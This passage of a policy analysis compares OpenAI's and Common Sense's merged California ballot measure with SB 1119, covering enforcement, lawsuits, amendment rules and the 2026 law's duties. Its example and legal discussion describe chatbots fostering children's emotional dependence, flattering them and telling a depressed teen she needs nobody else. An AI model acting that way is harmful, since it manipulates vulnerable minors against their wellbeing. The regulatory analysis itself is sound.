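Common Sense's announcement still described companion chatbots as "not safe for anyone under 18", yet the measure allowed companies to offer them to minors.

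The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the merged measure would cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year. Unlike the original Common Sense initiative, the merged measure had no registration fee, so more of the cost would have fallen on the state budget.

### Who could enforce it

The merged measure kept the private right of action for the duties already in SB 243, with the same damages, but only the Attorney General could enforce the new duties.

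The Attorney General could seek a court order and up to $1,000 per violation for failure to implement or maintain a required safeguard. The maximum was $10,000 for willful misconduct or for submitting materially false or misleading information. Bennett and colleagues described these as penalties for procedural violations only, but the required safeguards included measures against self-harm content and manipulation. A better criticism is that the penalty did not increase with the harm done.

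The measure also did not define a violation. If a company with 200,000 child accounts failed to offer time limits, the maximum penalty would be $1,000 if a court counted the missing feature as one violation, or $200 million if it counted one violation per account.

Under another clause, the Attorney General's exclusive powers would not prevent a child or parent from seeking damages for actual harm under other state laws, such as those on negligence or product liability, if they sued individually and "not as a class representative or member of a class". Bennett and colleagues wrote that this appeared to prevent class actions under any law.

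The clause did not go that far. The Attorney General's exclusive powers covered only the new duties, so families could have argued that nothing in the measure blocked a class action for negligence. A company would have answered that the clause deliberately protected only individual suits. This uncertainty alone could have discouraged lawyers from bringing class actions, which matter most when each family's losses are too small to justify a separate case.

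Finally, the measure would have barred claims under Section 17200, California's unfair competition law, for breaches of the new duties. That law lets some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who have lost money, sue over business practices that violate other laws. With the bar in place, a city attorney could not have used Section 17200 to enforce the new duties if the Attorney General did nothing. The bar did not apply to SB 243's duties, although the letter implied that it covered the whole measure.

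### An example: dependence without physical injury

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot for hours every day, withdraws from her friends and becomes depressed, but is not physically injured. In the table, the product is both a covered AI system and a companion chatbot, as ChatGPT can be.

| Duty | Would it apply to her? | Who could sue over a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate her age | Yes | Attorney General |
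| Assess and reduce the risk of depression | Only if physical injury was also foreseeable | Attorney General |
| Alert her parents | Only if the accounts were linked and the system detected a material risk of physical injury | Attorney General |
| Take measures against outputs designed to promote exclusive reliance on the AI | Yes, if the company treated her as a child | Attorney General |
| Offer time limits and memory controls | Yes | Attorney General |
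| Remind her to take a break every three hours (SB 243) | Yes, if the operator knew she was a minor | The girl, through her parents |

If the operator knew her age but failed to send 20 break reminders, and a court counted each one as a $1,000 violation, the family could seek $20,000 instead of its actual losses, such as $8,000 for therapy. SB 243 requires an "injury in fact" but does not limit this to physical injury. The family would still have to prove that the missing reminders caused the depression, which would be difficult.

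If the company sent every reminder but the chatbot kept telling her that she needed nobody else, the family could not sue under the measure, even though this is closer to what harmed her. The Attorney General could seek penalties, which would go to the state. Her parents could still sue individually for negligence or a defective product, as they could without the measure.

### Who should write and change the rules

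The merged measure kept the amendment rule from OpenAI's original initiative, which required a two-thirds vote and allowed only changes that furthered the measure's purposes. The purpose test might again have been a bigger obstacle than the two-thirds vote. One stated purpose was to require the Attorney General to enforce the rules, and a company could have cited it to challenge a later bill that let families sue. Legislators could more easily have defended a bill extending the rules to psychological harm, since the measure's first finding was that children's use of AI must be safe.

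The restriction was in one way narrower than the one in OpenAI's December initiative. The new text did not reprint SB 243's duties, such as the break reminders, so the Legislature could probably still have strengthened those duties by majority vote.

John Bennett, the director of CITED, suspected that OpenAI wanted the deal because of the two-thirds rule. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two", he said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Other advocates speculated that OpenAI feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media. Neither theory has much direct evidence.

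Senator Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough but thought lawmakers and the governor should decide the matter, after hearings with public comment. He also warned that a constitutional amendment would be too hard to update. The measure was not a constitutional amendment, so it would be easier to update than he feared, though still harder than an ordinary law. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the cooperation and added that the Legislature's role "remains unchanged".

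Bennett also complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates it had previously worked with on legislation. On February 12, after the campaign had stopped pursuing the measure, two other advocacy groups, Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), objected to "industry writing its own rules". In March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026) argued that the measure protected OpenAI and limited families' ability to sue. The coalition noted that at least seven families had sued the company over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, and that more than a million people a week, including adults, discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT.

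These facts are a good reason to distrust rules that OpenAI helped write, but they do not show which rules it wrote. Common Sense claimed authorship in January, but OpenAI (2026) later told Newsom of its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act".

Common Sense did not address the February letter's specific objections in its response, LAist reported, but repeated that the measure would be the country's strongest and most comprehensive law on young people and AI, "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature". OpenAI did not comment in time for the article. By April, the Assembly committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, found that supporters and opponents of a new chatbot bill seemed to agree that the Legislature was a far better place to settle the issue.

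## The campaign's money, its move to the Legislature and the 2026 law

In January the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the merged measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Common Sense's campaign had announced $1 million for its own initiative. Even $10 million was not a lot for a California ballot campaign, because collecting the signatures alone would have cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average.

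How much OpenAI paid is less clear. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state disclosure form that O'Leary signed on January 22, names the campaign committee but gives no amount for the company's contributions. The $61 billion figure on the form concerns the ownership of OpenAI's operating company, not a campaign payment. The San Francisco Standard later described the coalition behind the campaign as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, while Gizmodo wrote that the exact sum was unclear. The campaign probably never needed most of the pledge, since it stopped within days of getting permission to collect signatures.

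### The coalition that left out its sponsor's name

The committee operated as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. In March it asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called vague but fairly uncontroversial. On April 1 the Standard reported that the coalition's outreach emails and website had not mentioned OpenAI, and that some supporters had not known they were aligning themselves with the company. An unnamed nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading".

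At least two organizations withdrew their support, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, and Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, declined to join. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

OpenAI's role was partly public. The committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But "joining forces" made OpenAI sound like a new member of an independent group, and few people look up campaign filings before answering an email about child safety. The coalition wanted these groups for their credibility, so the omission mattered even if the priorities were harmless.

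Gizmodo also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could profit from the measure because he heads a company that sells age verification. The measure's text gives this theory little support, because it would have let chatbot companies use their own age estimates or signals from phones and app stores without buying anything from Altman's company.

### How the initiative ended

On February 10, the state cleared the merged measure for signature gathering. Hiltachk had until August 10 to submit the signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026). Common Sense met with the measure's critics in February, and by February 12 the sponsors had put the campaign on hold to negotiate with the Legislature.

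The hold had no legal effect. Hiltachk remained the proponent, so OpenAI could have restarted the petition in the spring without Common Sense's agreement. That is why, in March, EPIC and its allies were still asking the company to withdraw the measure.

OpenAI let it lapse instead. *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26219* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county officials on August 21 that the measure had failed for lack of signatures. Steyer's original initiative had failed for the same reason on July 7. The notices don't give the number of signatures collected, but it was probably small. The California Secretary of State (2026) marks measures that have reached 25 percent of the requirement, but marked neither of these.

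After June 25 the measure could no longer reach the November 2026 ballot, so it had lost most of its force as a threat well before August. Legislators settled the final text of SB 1119 without the kind of pressure they faced in 2018, when Mactaggart did not drop his privacy initiative until the governor had signed the bill he wanted.

### Two bills in the Legislature

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, and Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023. Bauer-Kahan and Wicks later joined Padilla in authoring SB 1119, the bill that reached the governor in September. The three legislators sponsored it themselves, so Common Sense, which had sponsored AB 1064, was now one of several supporters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes both bills as building on the initiative's framework.

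By July, Common Sense and several critics of its deal with OpenAI supported the bill. The committee's list of supporters included Common Sense, CITED and Encode, along with Children Now and the Los Angeles Unified School District. The committee did not list OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent.

The main opposition came from trade associations. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber also preferred legislation to a ballot measure, so OpenAI's initiative had not pleased the rest of the industry either.

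By July the Chamber's coalition had several objections:

- Children differ so much in resilience that companies could not apply a standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child".
- Prosecutors could seek punitive damages without showing that anyone had suffered harm.
- A company might face a separate penalty for each missed notice.
- The rule against "excessively sycophantic" replies was too subjective.

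TechNet complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. For example, SB 243 required break reminders every three hours, while SB 1119 required periodic notices that the user was talking to an AI, and neither text specified how the two requirements fitted together. The complaint was fair, and the final bill addressed it by deleting SB 243's separate duties toward known minors.

### The August negotiations

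Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that O'Leary worked with the bill's authors on behalf of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". A source told Forlini that the talks were sometimes intense but would not identify the most contentious points.

Forlini saw a reversal in OpenAI's strategy, because Lehane had written favorably in 2025 about efforts in Congress to pause state AI laws. But the change was already visible in January 2026, when OpenAI agreed to the merged measure.

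Legislators amended the bill on August 17 and August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The first amendments added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and the second removed it, according to successive summaries at CalMatters (2026). The August 28 amendments also removed punitive damages from families' lawsuits and ended a requirement to send every full audit report to the Attorney General.

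Without the general duty, a family suing under SB 1119 must identify a specific safeguard that the company failed to provide. The family can still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim, because the law leaves other remedies in place.

Politico reported that Altman tried to speak with Newsom that same week. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) added that a person familiar with the matter denied the two had spoken directly. It isn't clear whether Altman's outreach influenced the amendments. The trade associations had been objecting to punitive damages since at least July, so even without hearing from him, legislators would have known that the industry wanted those damages removed.

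OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), is also dated August 28. In it, OpenAI calls memory of past conversations "integral" to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had launched ten days earlier. The bill had moved in OpenAI's direction on memory. The July version would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The final text lets companies with effective guardrails turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, but it stays off for younger children unless a parent changes the setting.

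Other changes since July made the bill stricter. Several groups, including a teachers' union, had asked for a ban on simulated intimacy. The final text restricts romantic role-play, claims of a special relationship with the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

The bill passed on August 31, 64 to 4 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Adam Raine's parents called the law named after him "a serious and much needed step forward". Austin (2026) reported in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* that Newsom signed the bill on September 10, along with legislation on social media.

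### How SB 1119 compares with the merged measure

The table uses the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the January text of the merged measure.

| | Merged measure | SB 1119 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products covered | Most consumer chatbots that mainly simulate conversation | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them |
| Harms to assess | Significant physical injury | Physical, financial or severe psychological harm, serious privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination |
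| Time limits | Parents could set them | One hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them |
| Public enforcement of new duties | Attorney General only; up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | Attorney General and some local prosecutors; up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Family lawsuits over new duties | None under the measure | Actual damages for breaches of certain duties |
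| Independent audits | Every year, starting after state regulations that had no deadline | First by January 2029, or before a later product's release, then every two years |
| Start of main duties | 180 days after enactment | July 1, 2027 |
| Changes by the Legislature | Two-thirds vote, and only to further the measure's purposes | Majority vote |

#### Who is covered

The merged measure had a wider definition than SB 243, but the difference may be small in practice because the Assembly committee's staff and TechNet both read SB 243's definition as covering general-purpose chatbots. SB 1119 is stricter than the merged measure on voice assistants because it keeps SB 243's narrower exemption for smart speakers.

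SB 1119 also requires companies to use the age signals that the merged measure made optional. If no signal is available, they must rely on an age determination under another state law. They can instead give every user the protections for children.

A company that bans users under 18 escapes most of the law's duties, but it still has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so, and prosecutors can sue if it doesn't. Forlini therefore slightly overstated the exemption when writing that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18. The exemption does give companies a reason to shut teenagers out, which Newsom had wanted to avoid when he vetoed AB 1064. But SB 1119 leaves that choice to each company and specifies what a company must do if it keeps its teenage users.

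#### Harm and lawsuits

In the case of the 15-year-old who became depressed after a chatbot told her that she needed nobody else, the merged measure would have given her family no right to sue over those messages. Under SB 1119, the family can sue if the company failed to take reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance and that failure caused her serious emotional distress.

But she might recover less money under SB 1119. SB 243 allowed damages of at least $1,000 for each missed break reminder, or $20,000 for 20. SB 1119 repeals the reminder requirement and limits damages to actual harm, such as her $8,000 in therapy. Families cannot sue under SB 1119 over violations of its rules on data, risk assessments or audits. They can sue over advertising only if the company failed to take reasonable measures to keep prohibited ads out of the child's chats.

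Public penalties could be much larger under the law than under the merged measure. The law's penalties apply per affected child, so a company that negligently failed to provide a required time limit to 200,000 children would face a maximum of $1 billion. Under the merged measure, a court could have treated the same failure as one violation, with a penalty of $1,000.

#### Alerts to parents

The lawmakers behind the 2026 law promised in a press release that a parent would be notified of a credible threat of imminent self-harm, but the text requires less. A company can either notify the parent, if the accounts are linked, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The merged ballot measure made parental alerts the default for linked accounts,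 with an exception for the child's best interest.

#### Audits

SB 1119 sets a firm date for the first audits but requires less of auditors than Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have required them to test the chatbot's replies. Under SB 1119, auditors must report whether the company has adopted and followed adequate policies, and describe the testing behind its safeguards. The Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report only "for cause". Companies must publish a high-level summary within 90 days.

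Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This spares startups a large expense, but it probably also exempts many companion apps, whose makers have the most reason to encourage dependence.

#### Advertising and data

SB 1119 keeps the merged measure's ban on ads based on a child's activity on other companies' sites and apps, and also bars companies from using personal information from a child's chats to target ads. But it allows labeled ads based on interests a child expresses in the current session. A 14-year-old who asks about running shoes could see an ad for them, but the company couldn't use the request to build a profile of her.

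SB 1119 prohibits selling a child's chat data even with a parent's consent, whereas the merged measure would have allowed sales with consent. It is less clear whether companies can train AI on the chats. The law lets them use the data as necessary to "provide or maintain" a product the child requested, and a company could argue that training is part of maintaining a chatbot.

### Objections to the law

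TechNet had argued that fixed time limits make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The final text kept the limits, and nobody can change them unless a parent links an account. OpenAI wrote in its letter that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users turn to it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Those categories could include almost any question, but many teenagers do use it for homework, and a two-hour limit could interrupt them.

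The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that the rule on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment. Legislators replaced it with a rule on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is easier to understand but not much more precise.

The Assembly committee's staff defended the July bill by arguing that an adult would probably be legally liable for saying most of the restricted things to a child. That is true of sexual exploitation or encouraging suicide, but a teacher can legally praise a student too much. The rules on flattery and emotional reliance are therefore probably the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A Florida judge did reject Character.AI's First Amendment defense in the Setzer case, but the parties have since settled.

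Other groups wanted more protections. Oakland Privacy asked legislators to protect users of all ages, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted a ban on training AI with children's conversations, but the final text includes neither.

On October 7, less than a month after Newsom signed SB 1119, Common Sense urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that testing had found flaws in the company's safeguards for teens. The law doesn't require OpenAI to exclude teenagers, and neither would the ballot measure the two organizations wrote together.

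### When the duties begin

The rule on determining users' ages has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The safeguards, risk assessments and limits on advertising and data follow on July 1. The Attorney General has until January 1, 2028, to set up a system for consumer complaints. If another bill, AB 1405, does not take effect by January 1, 2027, SB 1119 will apply its own standards for auditors' independence and competence.

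The staggered dates seem to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors without delaying the repeal, so those duties should end on January 1, but their replacements don't begin until July. In between, companies would still need a suicide-prevention protocol, but neither law would require break reminders for a user known to be 13 or SB 243's specific measures against sexually explicit images.
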